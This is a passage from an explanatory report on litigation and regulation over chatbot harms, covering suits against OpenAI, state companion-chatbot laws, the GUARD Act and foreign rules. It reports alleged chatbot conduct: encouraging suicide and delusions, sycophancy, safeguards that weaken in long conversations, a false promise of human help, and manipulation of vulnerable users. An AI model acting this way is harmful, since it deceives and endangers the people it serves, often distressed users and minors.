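Seeborg's ruling keeps the suit by Soelberg's estate in federal court, while his mother's estate is suing in state court on largely the same grounds. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations. Courthouse News reported that Seeborg accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law" on when a federal judge should give way to a state court.

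Joshi's suit, also in federal court, adds an unusual claim, negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they know to be dangerous. Joshi argues that OpenAI kept giving the gunman access to ChatGPT although his messages showed what he might do. To succeed, she would have to show that the company knew or should have known this, and the fact that its software held the messages may not be enough.

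There is some precedent for holding technology companies responsible. In March 2026 courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against prominent social media companies for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Chatbot plaintiffs make a similar argument about design, and Section 230 may be less of an obstacle for them. That American law protects websites from liability for their users' posts, which make up most of what social networks carry, but it seems a poor fit for text that a company's own model has produced.

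### Suits by state governments

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Sam Altman as a defendant too. Four of its ten claims rest on the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is also asking the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

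On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Iowa added a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

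In these suits, a state that claims deception has to prove that the company misled consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. The state might rely on an advertisement or an age rating and an internal test that contradicts it. A victory for the states would therefore provide little evidence of how often chatbots kill people.

The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so as evidence they are closer to one investigation than to eight. But each case, like Florida's, is in its own state's courts, so OpenAI could win one and lose another. A single loss might lead it to change how it describes or designs ChatGPT everywhere.

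### New laws on companion chatbots

Legislatures have moved faster than the courts. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Parents who had sued were among those pressing Congress to act. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee in September 2025 that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The table compares the two state laws as enacted with the federal bill as introduced.

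| | California's SB 243 | New York's law | Proposed GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | When a reasonable person could be misled, with reminders every three hours for known minors | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every 30 minutes |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide |
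| Minors | Reminders to take breaks, and measures against sexual content | No separate rules | A ban on AI companions, enforced through age checks |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Fines of up to $100,000 |

The GUARD Act would go furthest, but it is still a bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

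The two state laws would have helped more in some of the recorded cases than in others. A clear notice that the chatbot was not human might have kept Thongbue Wongbandue at home, but Jaswant Singh Chail already knew that his companion was software. Jonathan Gavalas and Adam Raine both died even though their chatbots had referred them to crisis services, so a company could follow a crisis-referral protocol and still not prevent a death like theirs.

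From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. This would give outsiders a regular figure that they now lack, but a rise could mean either that more users are in distress or that companies are better at detecting it. Neither law requires a company to test for sycophancy, or to show before release that its safeguards keep working through a long conversation. SB 243's most important provision may be the right to sue, because a user who can prove that a company broke a specific rule does not first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product.

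### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly defines software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a case is so technical that a victim would struggle excessively to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume the point if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

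Yet the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which raises the same problem as the mushroom book. European judges will still have to decide whether a dangerous answer counts as faulty software or bad information.

The EU's AI Act regulates companies before anyone sues. It requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager, though a regulator would have to show more than ordinary flattery.

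In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under existing privacy law, partly because Luka had no effective way to check users' ages. The authority did not have to prove that the chatbot had injured anyone.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. They would have required a person to take over when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The takeover requirement goes further than the American state laws. It would provide the human help that ChatGPT falsely promised Zane Shamblin, but staff would have to read some of users' most private messages. Australia has used industry codes to require companion services to keep children away from sexual and self-harm content. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced after the Tumbler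 Ridge shooting, concerns how companies respond to a crisis.

### What lawsuits bring to light and what they distort

A court can make a chatbot's developer hand over internal messages, which researchers cannot do, although they can test the chatbot or study logs that users donate. In discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, plaintiffs can ask for test results, emails and records of who approved a release, and can question staff under oath. The lawyers in the California cases expect terabytes of data. This evidence could show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, and what its testers wrote about sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

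Courts can also act quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. About a week later, a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A court had already released Meta's internal documents about AI companions for minors.

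Evidence that lawyers obtain does not always become public. Judges can seal private or commercially sensitive material, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the evidence in court. The Garcia case settled, and outsiders still do not know what Character.AI had tested before Setzer died.

The public sees only selected material, as the dispute over Adam Raine's chats showed, and lawyers write to persuade. In their motion for coordination, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which is more than psychiatrists have established. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". This is his opinion of the chat log, and no court has tested it.

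The lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample of chatbot conversations. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and a family without a saved log may struggle to find a lawyer. The growth from 12 coordinated suits to 33 shows that more people are suing. That could happen even while chatbots become safer, because several of the suits concern conversations from a year or more earlier.
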